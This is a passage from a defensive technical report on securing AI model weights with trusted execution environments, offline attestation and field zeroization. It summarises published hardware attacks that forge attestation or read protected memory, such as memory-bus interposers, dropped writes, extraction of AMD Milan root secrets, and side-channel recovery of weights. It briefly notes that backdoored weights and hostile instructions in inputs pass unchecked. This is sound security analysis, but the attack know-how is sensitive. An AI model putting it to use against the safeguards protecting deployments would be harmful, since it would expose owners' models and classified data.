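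Source code is not enough if one party alone compiles it, because that party could add something in the process. The remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. The ministry and the company each compile the source and compare the results. Even a timestamp or an unrecorded library version can make the files differ. NVIDIA says that parties often settle for signed software and agreed measurements without fully reviewing each other's code. It accepts that high-assurance deployments, which surely include those on secret networks, may need a full review.

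The ministry is also protected by its network's lack of an ordinary connection to the company, so a malicious program would still have to get stolen data past the guard. The company has no comparable protection. Its weights are in a building it does not control, and AMD designed its protections on the assumption that whoever physically holds the server will not attack the chips. A TEE can protect the company from a curious administrator or a thief with a stolen password, but it is much weaker against a government that decides to take the weights. The ministry can also use its own access to query the model and train a copy on the answers.

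How well the weights are protected depends largely on where the key service runs. Having the cloud provider run it is convenient, but the provider could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the company's guarantee broken if any other party controls the service and is restrained only by software rules. The company could run the service on its own computer, but on an isolated network that computer would have to be inside the ministry's perimeter.

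A third option is to run the key service inside the TEE. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's top two security levels effectively require this. The setup is awkward to build because some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage of their own. One workaround is to keep the virtual machine running constantly, with the key in its encrypted memory. A power cut would then erase the key, so the company would need another secure way to restore the model.

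### Attestation without the manufacturer's servers

A signed report is useful only if someone can check the signature. For an AMD chip, according to Asad and colleagues, the verifier downloads the certificates that lead back to AMD's root key, a certificate for the individual chip, and a list of certificates that AMD has revoked, all from AMD. Checks on Intel and NVIDIA hardware also rely on information from the manufacturers. A verifier on a secret network cannot contact these manufacturers, so staff must download the files elsewhere and import them. The files are small and signed, so they are easy to send through an inward diode.

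The root certificate causes the least trouble. Asad and colleagues advise every verifier to keep its own trusted copy, because an attacker on the network could replace it with a false one during a download.

The certificate for each chip needs more planning because it is valid only for that chip and one firmware version. A ministry could record the chip numbers and collect the certificates before the servers enter the building, but every later firmware update would require a new set. AMD lets a chip run new firmware for a time while still signing with the key for the old version. This was meant to cover delays at AMD, but it would also give an isolated site time to import the new certificates. Certificate requests include the chip's number and firmware version, which could reveal information about the ministry's systems. AMD offers enrolled cloud providers another kind of certificate that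 does not identify the chip.

Revocation is the hardest part to do offline. If a site imports the revocation list on the first of each month and AMD revokes a stolen key on the second, the site will accept forged reports made with that key for about four weeks. An enemy on the low side cannot forge a new list but might be able to hold one back. A ministry could set the verifier to reject any list older than 30 days, but then a missed delivery would stop the model from loading.

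Staff also have to update the key service's list of approved measurements. When the company replaces a version of its software because of a security flaw, they must remove the old version's measurement. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, obtain the weights key in the normal way and then exploit the flaw. On an isolated network, staff may learn of the flaw late.

An AMD chip can check a virtual machine's software entirely offline. The machine's owner can sign a statement of the expected measurement and supply it before the launch. If the chip computes a different measurement, the launch fails and the altered software never runs.

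### How much slower a protected model runs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same disks and GPUs, once with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode on and once with both off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which also publishes attestation tools, so they have an interest in finding low overhead, but they reported bad results along with good ones.

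For inference, the table shows the loss in output per second. For training, it shows the extra time per step.

| Workload | GPUs | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, varying numbers of users | 1 | Within 1%, about the level of noise |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, tuned, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, tuned, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
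| MiniMax-M2.7, tuned, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14.4% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| Training a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of its parts at a time | 8 | 11% |

The patched single-GPU setup did less well in a separate test of ten combinations of prompt and answer length, with a median loss of 1.2% and a worst case of 6.5%. Training the 41-billion-parameter model in 8-bit numbers took 24% longer.

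The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down, so the delays come from communication. Each task the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because the command is encrypted. In one test with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, a step that produced one token for each of eight requests took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The 2.28-millisecond difference corresponds to the added delay from about 185 tasks. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of tasks and submitting them together. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

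The large penalty for Qwen3-8B has a related cause. Normally, the server copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. The patched software moves the copying into a separate thread so the GPU can keep working.

Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up. Encryption takes 10 to 18% of the bandwidth on those links, and software cannot recover it. The slowdown is largest while the model reads a prompt, when the GPUs exchange the most data, so the percentage overhead falls as answers get longer. The imagery model reads a lot of video and writes a very short alert, so its overhead on eight GPUs could be closer to 14% than to 3%. However, Asad and Grunseid tested language models on text. A model small enough for one GPU would avoid the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs.

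Loading also takes longer, because data moves from the main processor to a GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a one-terabyte model at the same time, loading takes about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for weeks.

NVIDIA claims that a GPU in confidential mode reaches up to 98% of its unprotected performance, which is consistent with the tuned results but not with those from the standard software. A ministry that installs an ordinary serving program and turns on confidential mode could lose a third of its capacity. Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up or attestation time, and they used a single server. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct route between a network card and GPU memory, so a model spread over several servers may slow down more.

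### Limits by design

Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software is safe or what has happened to it since. For example, if the approved program has a flaw in the code that opens video files, a malicious clip could take control of the program inside the TEE, where the weights are already decrypted. The attacker would then be harder for the ministry's security staff to detect, because the isolation that keeps administrators out also prevents staff from inspecting that memory from the host.

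A TEE also does not protect against hostile instructions in the video or a backdoor in the weights. The key service checks the software around the weights but cannot detect what the model learned.

The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and can stop it at any time, and anyone who controls the server room can cut the power. AMD and NVIDIA both say they do not protect against denial of service. The hypervisor can also observe when the virtual machine pauses and how long its operations take, which may reveal something about the data. NVIDIA lists such side channels among the remaining risks.

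The manufacturers are less consistent about physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's design should stop "basic physical attacks", such as inserting a device into a memory or data connection to record the traffic. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes all physical attacks. AMD's threat model excludes devices on the memory connection, and researchers have already built working versions of these devices. A buyer should plan on the narrower promise, since the system is secure only if both companies' parts are. This leaves current products short of RAND's two highest levels, which call for TEEs that resist physical attack. A locked and guarded data centre can make up for some of this shortfall.

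Thiergart and colleagues criticise Blackwell's dependence on the main processor. The dependence arises because the driver that holds the session key runs inside the confidential virtual machine. An attacker who breaks the AMD or Intel protection can read the weights before the driver encrypts them for the GPU, even if NVIDIA's own hardware has no flaw.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the key service releases the weights key directly to the AI chip. The main processor would then only forward data it could not read. Ascend-CC, the 2024 research design, also leaves the main processor out of the trusted computing base. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to write such features into their contracts before the manufacturer finalises a chip. They also want buyers to test a sample on delivery to confirm that the host cannot read the chip's memory, that its attestation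 is valid and that it rejects unsigned firmware. These tests could reveal a missing or broken feature, but they would probably miss a weakness deliberately hidden in the silicon.

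## How trusted hardware has been broken

Researchers have broken TEEs from Intel and AMD, using either a device inside the server or software alone. Some attacks read or change protected memory. Others forge the signed report that a key service checks before it releases a model's weights. Forgery can do more damage because the service may then send the weights to a machine with no protection. These attacks were research demonstrations, and none targeted a classified system.

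### Devices on the memory bus

A server's main processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules. An attacker can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot to record the traffic. The processor encrypts what it writes, so the recording contains only ciphertext. On current Intel and AMD servers, however, this encryption is deterministic:

C = E(K, A, P)

Here C is the ciphertext of a 16-byte block, K is the secret key, A is the block's address and P is its contents. If the processor writes the same contents to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext both times, and an observer can see the match without knowing the key.

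Suppose one block in the drone example records only whether the imagery model has found a vehicle. The observer sees two ciphertexts at that address and doesn't know which means "vehicle". If an accomplice drives a truck past the drone, the ciphertext that appears next is the one that means "vehicle", and the observer can read that block from then on. This works only for data with few possible values. A block of eight 16-bit weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list. Attackers have therefore concentrated on cryptographic keys, which software often processes in small pieces.

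In autumn 2025, two groups published interposer attacks on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap recorded ciphertexts and matched them to values. Battering RAM redirected memory addresses, building on BadRAM, a 2024 attack that altered the data a memory module supplies about its own size. If the stated size is twice the real one, two addresses lead to the same physical location, and an attacker can reach protected data through the second address. A check at start-up can find such duplicates, but Battering RAM creates them only after the check, as Shen and Qin explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026).

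TEE.fail followed on 28 October 2025 and extended the WireTap method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes equipment built for under $1,000, compared with the $170,000 cited in earlier work, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The attack also works on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, which can hide ciphertexts from the hypervisor but not from someone recording them on the bus.

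The attacker also needs control of the operating system. An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules with 16 channels to run TDX, and the interposer can monitor only one channel. Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel, and forced the processor to fetch it from memory instead of its internal cache. A technician without administrator rights could not do this on a working server, but someone who owns or captures the machine can install their own operating system.

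Chuang and colleagues mainly targeted the key that certifies an Intel processor's attestation software. To sign with this key, the program splits a secret number into short pieces and uses each one to look up an entry in a table. If the pieces are four bits long, for example, the table has 16 entries. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertext of every entry can see which one the program fetches, and so learns four bits from each fetch. A single signature reveals enough to calculate the key, which the attacker can then use to sign a false TDX report on any computer. The machine the researchers attacked had all the current updates, and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted.

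The stolen key also undermines NVIDIA's confidential mode, although nobody broke into the GPU. A key service checks one report from the main processor and another from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the first and took the second from a different computer. The software they tested didn't detect that the reports came from separate machines, so it accepted a language-model application running without TEE protection. In the drone example, the service would release the imagery model's weights to a server whose administrator could copy them.

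*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's newer B300 systems still depend on the main processor in this way and that the host also controls the network linking their GPUs.

DDRop, a September 2026 attack, interferes with memory writes instead of reading ciphertexts. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that makes a memory module discard selected writes without alerting the processor. When the processor later reads one of those locations, it gets the old contents, which still decrypt correctly because the encryption does not guarantee freshness (that the data is current).

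For example, if the processor updates a table that records which memory a virtual machine may use, a dropped write leaves the old entry in place. De Meulemeester and colleagues used dropped writes to put a protected virtual machine on Intel TDX into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The effect on AMD is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The device costs under $200, and the attacker again needs software control of the server. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory, which made them easier to notice. DDRop's board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

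### The root secret in AMD's Milan processors

Shen and Qin needed no physical access to extract the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. The secret is a 256-bit number stored in fuses, microscopic elements that the chip can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Milan derives its signing keys from this number through a chain of hashes:

s₂₅₅ = root secret, sₙ₋₁ = H(sₙ)

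H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The chip derives the keys for firmware version n from sₙ. Version 5 can therefore calculate the keys for version 4 but not for version 6. If an attacker loads old firmware with a known flaw, that firmware cannot sign a report that passes as a newer version.

In the first of the attack's two stages, Shen and Qin ran their own code on the small security processor that signs reports. They used a flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. On Milan, the firmware's signature covers the encrypted file but not its decrypted contents. Someone who changes the decryption key can therefore change the instructions the chip runs without invalidating the signature. A second key is supposed to prevent such changes, but it is identical in every Milan chip, so anyone who extracts it from one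 chip can use it against all the others.

This stage alone did not defeat the hash chain, because AMD had already raised the firmware's version number in response to the flaw. An attacker who ran the old firmware could get only the old keys.

The second stage gets around that limit because Milan stops firmware from reading the secret fuses but still lets it change them. An attacker can set one fuse to 1, restart the server and check whether the signing key has changed. If it has, the original bit was 0. Otherwise it was already 1. After 256 rounds, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes per restart, the attacker knows the whole secret. The process overwrites the chip's copy of the secret, but the attacker now has the original, which AMD's certificates match.

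Shen and Qin also found a faster method. They could change other fuses so that the chip accepted firmware signed with their own key, and give that firmware the highest version number, 255. The chip would then provide the top value in the chain, from which they could calculate all the others.

Updates do not help once an attacker has the root secret, because it gives them the keys for every firmware version, including ones AMD has not released yet. They can forge a report that shows a fully updated server, and a key service cannot tell the forged report from a real one. AMD cannot replace the secret or the start-up code in chips it has already sold. The safest response is to remove any machine with a suspect chip from the list of trusted machines.

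The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the flash memory that stores its firmware. A server administrator can often rewrite that memory remotely. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against an administrator with this access.

AMD published an advisory on the first stage in May 2026. It told Shen and Qin that the second stage required no action because it depended on the first, which used a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This argument is weak because AMD cannot remove that flaw from existing Milan chips, and the second stage defeats the versioned keys meant to contain it.

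AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first stage. Shen and Qin tested only Milan chips, so their work does not show whether the fuses in newer chips have the same weakness.

### Software flaws that manufacturers have fixed

AMD and Intel have issued fixes for three other serious flaws disclosed in 2026. In each case, the attacker already controls the host.

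| Flaw | What the attacker can do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Run code inside a protected virtual machine | Processor updates in July and October 2025, with some embedded models due in April 2026 |
| Fabricked, demonstrated on AMD Zen 5 | Read and change protected memory, and forge reports | Firmware updates, including for Zen 3 and Zen 4 |
| Intel TDX migration flaw | Put a virtual machine into debug mode while it moves between servers | New TDX software released between September and December 2025 |

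StackWarp lets an attacker on a second thread of the same processor core alter the stack pointer, which a program uses to track where to continue after each subtask. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the researchers recovered a private key from a single faulty signature. They recommend installing the updates and temporarily disabling hyperthreading, the feature that lets two threads share a core, for the most sensitive virtual machines.

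The Fabricked attack on AMD's SEV-SNP starts before the protection is active. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that malicious motherboard firmware can skip the steps that lock the chip's memory routing. The attacker then diverts the data that should set up the table of memory permissions. SEV-SNP reports a successful start even though the table is not in place. The researchers reported a 100% success rate.

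*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found the migration flaw and four less serious ones that could leak memory from Intel's own TDX software. Intel fixed all five before their disclosure in February 2026. It then planned to update its attestation data so that customers could check whether a server had the fixes. An isolated network has to import that data along with the fixes.

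Researchers have studied GPU isolation less. *PAGE404* (2026) breaks the separation between partitions of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which combines a main processor with a GPU. The paper's reviewers thought it was the first security analysis of that system. They noted that the attack did not recover a language model's inputs or outputs and might not work on other designs. Even so, a ministry should be cautious about running secret and unclassified models in separate partitions of one GPU.

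### Altered chips, counterfeits and compromised firmware

Some attackers may reach the equipment before the buyer does. Counterfeit parts are the best-documented problem. In 2012, the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain. Criminals often relabel used or rejected chips and sell them for profit. These parts may fail when they are needed, but they usually contain nothing designed for spying.

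There is also evidence of tampering during delivery. An NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed surveillance implants and sent it on. The evidence for hidden chips added during manufacture is much weaker. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had put such chips on Supermicro server boards, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

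Shen and Qin describe how a dishonest supplier could use the first stage of their Milan attack to put hidden code on a server's security processor before delivery. The server would still start normally, and the attack works even if the manufacturer has locked the server to its own signed firmware. A buyer who checks SEV-SNP attestation should notice the old firmware version, unless the attacker also has the root secret. Buyers who do not use attestation would be much less likely to notice. AMD's Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors have the same flaw but lack the versioned keys. Staff can remove the hidden code by rewriting the flash memory with an official firmware image.

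The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, and suggests X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. These methods can find a relabelled part, an extra component on a board or an interposer under a memory module. They are unlikely to find a few altered transistors among the billions in a processor, particularly if the inspectors have no trusted chip to compare it with. Laboratories can examine a chip layer by layer, but this destroys it.

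Sampling also works poorly against a targeted attack. If an enemy alters one server in a shipment of 1,000 and staff inspect 50 at random, they have a 5% chance of choosing the altered one. Sampling works better against counterfeits because a dishonest dealer is likely to supply many bad parts. The buyer can make targeting harder by hiding which servers will do classified work until after delivery.

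Thiergart and colleagues also recommend using several suppliers where possible, approving manufacturers in advance and extending security requirements to subcontractors. They mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme as a possible source for some components. Private companies can generally use it only for government contracts, so a defence ministry would have an advantage over them.

### When "out of scope" is a reasonable answer

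After TEE.fail, Intel said that it still considered such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope. Both companies also consider DDRop out of scope.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat these products are meant to address. Chuang and colleagues add that many customers buy TEEs because they don't want to trust the data-centre operator, but the manufacturers rely on that operator to protect the hardware. The strength of the vendors' answer therefore depends on where the server is and who controls the building.

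The answer is reasonable in a guarded vault where two cleared people must always be present, because an attacker would have to install an interposer in front of a colleague and also gain control of the software. The ministry can make this harder by giving administrator passwords to one group and server access to another. But these precautions do not protect an AI company from the ministry itself, which controls both groups.

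A contractor's data centre is riskier. Technicians routinely open servers to replace memory modules, so they could install a device like DDRop's. The device costs under $200, which is unlikely to deter an attacker, and a stolen administrator password could provide software control. The buyer should not rely on the TEE to prevent such an attack. The data centre needs locked racks, cameras, tamper-evident seals and a record of everyone who opens a server.

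For a server in a vehicle, the attack labeled "out of scope" is the one the owner should expect. An enemy who captures the server can take as long as they like and install their own operating system. A stolen attestation key works on other computers, so the enemy might also use it to request weights from a key service at headquarters. To prevent this, staff would have to remove the captured server from the list of trusted machines before the enemy made the request.

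### Proof of a machine's location

Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of processor but not where they are. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related problem with secure connections that use attestation. In a study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, an attacker redirected a connection to a compromised machine even though the client had checked a genuine server's attestation report. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

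*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second report from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that keeps its own keys. The data-centre operator issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers. When a server starts, the TPM records measurements of the host software. The attestation software can use a particular signing key only if those measurements match the approved ones.

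The protected virtual machine includes a hash of that key in its attestation report. A key service checks that this report and the TPM report refer to the same key and software. If an attacker runs the virtual machine at home and uses a TPM report from a server in the data centre, the keys should not match.

Rezabek and colleagues estimate that the extra check takes about 0.6 seconds, including both reports and their comparison, which hardly matters when a service releases a model's weights once a month. Availability was a bigger problem, because only Google, of the five cloud providers they surveyed, offered all the features needed for both versions of their design.

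The method shows that a server is on the operator's register, but does not measure the server's position. If a thief carries the whole machine away, the TPM goes with it, so the method requires operators to erase the TPM's sensitive keys before equipment leaves. Rezabek and colleagues also assume that nobody tampers with hardware inside the data centre and that attackers cannot forge the processor's signature.

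TEE.fail breaks that last assumption. The key service therefore also needs a list of the individual processors in the building, as Chuang and colleagues recommend, so that it can reject reports signed with a key stolen from a processor elsewhere. A key stolen from a listed processor would still work until staff removed that processor from the list.

A ministry could issue its own certificates for the servers in a vault. Rezabek and colleagues suggest combining such a system with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. This approach works much less well for a vehicle because its location changes and the enemy may capture the processor and the TPM together.

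### Stronger memory encryption

Better memory encryption would address the weaknesses that interposers exploit. If the processor used a new value each time it encrypted a block, identical contents would produce different ciphertexts, so the observer's dictionary would be useless. To stop DDRop as well, the processor would have to check that each block was the latest version.

Intel's older SGX technology for personal computers had stronger protection of this kind, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that protection on servers to support up to a terabyte. Restoring it would take more memory. For example, if every 64-byte block needed an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte check value, a terabyte of protected memory would require another 250 gigabytes. The processor would also have to stop an attacker from replacing these values with old ones, and reading and verifying them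 would slow memory access.

Chuang and colleagues say that making such protection work at this scale needs more research. Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption circuits in current processors, so customers would have to buy new processors.

Software can offer a partial remedy in the meantime. An article quoted in a comment on Schneier's post describes adding a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data before encryption. This doubles the memory the data needs, so it suits a few cryptographic keys better than a whole model. The counter would make repeated ciphertexts rare but would not stop DDRop, because an old block would still decrypt correctly along with its old counter.

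## Protecting AI in field equipment that can be captured

Guards and locked racks can make up for weaknesses in trusted hardware, but a unit in the field has neither, and the enemy may capture its truck with the computer inside.

The equipment also has to be small and able to work without a network connection. Maule (2022), in *Tactical ISR/C2 Integration with AI/ML Augmentation*, looked for servers that could run AI at small naval outposts despite constraints such as little space, limited power, heat, vibration and unreliable connections. Maule evaluated configurations from three manufacturers and found only one that was small, efficient and rugged enough. Maule also stopped testing one Microsoft product because it needed a connection to Microsoft's public cloud.

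Models small enough to fit on captured field equipment can be stolen quickly. Sending a 4 GB model over a connection capped at 1 Mbit/s would take about nine hours, but an enemy with the unencrypted disk could copy it in eight seconds at 500 MB/s.

### From power-on to a running model

Suppose a truck carries a small version of the imagery model. When the crew switches on the computer, the processor runs a short program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip. This program reads the bootloader from flash memory and checks its digital signature, using a public key whose hash is stored in the chip's fuses. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the AI software. If any signature is wrong, the computer stops. This process is called secure boot.

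A power cut during secure boot does little harm because the sequence starts again. A cut during an update can leave a half-written bootloader, so designers keep two copies and switch to the new one only after it passes its checks. Attackers can also deliberately lower the voltage for a very brief moment, which, if timed right, may make the processor skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature. Chips built for hostile places therefore monitor their own voltage and repeat important checks.

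The model is still encrypted on the disk, and a security chip such as a TPM holds the key. As each program loads, the chip adds the program's hash to a running fingerprint, much as AMD's processors do for a protected virtual machine. The chip releases the key only if the final fingerprint matches the one recorded when the owner stored, or "sealed", the key. If an enemy starts the computer with a different operating system, the fingerprint doesn't match and the chip withholds the key. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for similar features inside data-centre AI chips, including secure key storage and an identity installed in the hardware.

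Sealing alone does not protect a truck whose computer starts without authenticating the crew. The approved software produces the right value no matter who presses the power button, so the chip would release the key to the enemy too. The crew therefore needs to supply a PIN or a removable token. If the chip erases the key after ten wrong guesses, the enemy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN. A token gives no protection if the crew flees and leaves it in the slot.

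Once the key is released, the computer decrypts the weights into its memory. Encrypting that memory helps, but an enemy with the right equipment could still try the memory-bus attacks that researchers have used on servers. Cutting the power is a good emergency measure because ordinary memory then loses its contents within seconds or minutes, or longer if it is cooled. An enemy who captures a running computer will therefore try to keep it powered.

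### Tamper sensors and zeroization

*Protect the gatekeeper*, a blog post by the military electronics company Mercury Systems, lists ways to protect cross-domain equipment from physical attack. Sensors can detect an opened case, movement or a change in temperature, while hard coatings and tightly packed parts make it difficult to insert a probe. The company claims that such protection lets customers use the equipment without guards and dedicated secure rooms, but the post gives no test results.

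The sensors need a battery to work while the computer is off. Designers can keep the key in memory powered by the same battery, so a dead or disconnected battery also erases the key. If the key is in permanent storage instead, a dead battery disables the sensors but leaves the key intact.

An attacker may be able to bypass a sensor by X-raying the case to find it and drilling elsewhere. A fine wire mesh around the circuit board makes this harder, because the drill is likely to break a wire and trigger the alarm. But an enemy who captures ten identical computers can experiment on nine, even if that ruins them, to learn how to open the tenth.

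When a sensor detects tampering, the computer zeroizes (erases) its secrets. It can erase a 32-byte key in a fraction of a second, which makes the encrypted model on the disk useless. Overwriting the whole model takes longer, and a flash drive may keep old copies in cells that ordinary software cannot reach. The computer also has to clear the decrypted weights from memory.

A crew can trigger zeroization by pressing a button, if it has time. Headquarters can trigger it by radio, unless the enemy jams the signal or shields the captured truck. A timer that erases the key unless headquarters renews it every 24 hours needs no action from the crew, but it also disables the model if the radio link is down for a day.

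### The EP-3 on Hainan

The loss of a US Navy spy plane shows how badly improvised destruction can go. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an EP-3E over the South China Sea, and the damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held its crew of 24 for 11 days.

Reports from two US investigations of the incident are public. The Navy released a censored report under freedom-of-information law, and CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets* summarises it. The more detailed report, the U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP 3 Damage Assessment*, was never officially declassified but became public through Edward Snowden's leaks, as The Intercept's *Snowden documents reveal scope of secrets exposed to China* (2017) describes.

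The loss of the encryption devices caused little damage. Sixteen remained on the plane, but the crew had zeroized them all, which the investigators considered completely effective. The crew also threw out an estimated 95% of the paper keys and codebooks. They tore up the rest by hand, and experts could probably reassemble the pieces. The military replaced nearly all the affected keys within 15 hours, but replacing a worldwide GPS key with 250,000 users took until 12 April.

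The computers had no such protection. The plane carried no shredder, and the crew's main tool was a dull hatchet about 16 inches long. They used it on three laptops and probably destroyed one hard drive. Other operators smashed screens and controls, but the more sensitive signal processors survived. Someone used a metal box of codebooks as a hammer until it burst open, and the crew lost time picking up the contents.

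The investigators later tested similar computers by dropping and stamping on them. In all three tests, they could not rule out recovery of the data.

Poor training and communication made things worse. Only one crew member had ever taken part in a destruction drill in flight, and eight reported no training at all. Many could not hear orders through their helmets. Nobody told the officer in charge of the communications intelligence material that the pilot intended to land. The officer expected the plane to come down at sea and chose not to throw the material out.

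The two investigations differ on how much time the crew had. The censored Navy report refers to "very little time prior to landing", while the U.S. Navy and NSA team concluded that there was enough time to throw out everything sensitive. A trained crew might have managed it, but this crew was in shock and had hardly practised. Pressing a button that erases one key would have been much easier for them.

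Erasing too early can also disable equipment the crew still needs. During the destruction, the crew cut the power to a satellite radio, which erased its frequencies. An officer remembered the right frequency after landing, and the radio's encryption device still had its key, so the crew could send a last message before zeroizing the device. The investigators recommended telling crews which equipment to leave alone until they no longer need it.

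A single command could overwrite the disks on the Air Force's RC-135 spy planes, but the process took about three hours. The investigators suggested encrypting laptops so that a captured one would be useless.

A similar failure happened 33 years earlier, when North Korea seized the USS Pueblo. According to the Department of Defense's *Section V Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the crew's attempt to destroy the material was so ineffective that most of it was compromised.

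Capture is more serious when the equipment holds an AI model. Owners can protect future messages by replacing a stolen encryption key, but stolen weights keep working. The key that decrypts the model must therefore be erased before the enemy can use it.

### Reading a model from power and radio emissions

If the computer still runs after capture, the enemy may be able to recover parts of the model without breaking its encryption. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Researchers record these variations as "traces" and compare them with the traces that different weights would produce.

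Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this method on the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, two small NVIDIA computers. Their main target was an image-recognition network, which makes the attack relevant to the drone example. The chip computes a weighted sum in steps:

sₖ = sₖ₋₁ + wₖxₖ

Here sₖ is the sum after step k, wₖ is an unknown weight and xₖ is the input. If the attacker knows sₖ₋₁ and xₖ, they can try possible values of wₖ and keep the one whose predicted emissions best match the traces. They then use that weight to calculate sₖ. In practice, one step may involve several weights.

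*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, October 2026) recovered a single weight from a tiny neural network on a microcontroller. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, October 2026) recovered words that a language model was writing on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer.

| Device | Access | What the researchers recovered | Accuracy or time |
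|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | Probe near the chip, known architecture, many inputs | Weights and biases | 2 to 12 days of preparation, then 5 or 6 minutes per weight |
| Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller | Power measurements, chosen inputs | One exact 32-bit weight | 99% success with 171 traces |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Llama 3.2 1B | Probe under the circuit board | Output words and the general meaning of prompts | 97.2% for 50 known keywords |

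These results fall far short of copying a large model. The microcontroller's network has only 67 weights, and Fillo and colleagues practised the attack on the same board they then attacked. At five minutes per weight, a model with five million weights would take about 48 years on one machine, or 17 days on 1,000 machines. A 4 GB model with one byte per weight would take 1,000 machines about 38 years. Horvath and colleagues note that attackers can split the work among many machines, so a state could copy moderate-size models.

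The Raspberry Pi attack did not recover weights. It used the published model's vocabulary data, and Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's speed and arranged for each keyword to be the second word of the answer. When a keyword was absent from their practice data, it was still among the top 100 of about 128,000 candidates in 67% of cases. Such an attack could help an enemy who hides a probe near a working device learn what soldiers are asking it.

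An attacker who does not know the model's architecture has to work it out first. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) describes how to distinguish architectures by their timing and electromagnetic emissions.

Chips that do many calculations at once are harder to attack because their signals overlap. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites an attack on a highly parallel accelerator that worked only for filters with one input and one output channel. But according to Alhalawani and colleagues, *Kraken* (2026) extended weight extraction to Tensor Cores, the specialised AI circuits in newer NVIDIA chips.

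An enemy would probably try to get the decryption key first, because it may be only 256 bits long, it unlocks the whole model, and researchers have used power measurements to extract such keys since the 1990s. The security chip therefore needs protection against these measurements too.

NVIDIA acknowledged the Jetson findings and advised customers to prevent physical access, but that advice does not help once an enemy has captured the equipment. Designers can split each number into random parts so that a single measurement reveals less, although the extra calculations take time and power. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) looks at adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, a family of small AI chips. Zeroization is the simpler defence because an enemy cannot measure a model that no longer runs.

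### Several classification levels in one small device

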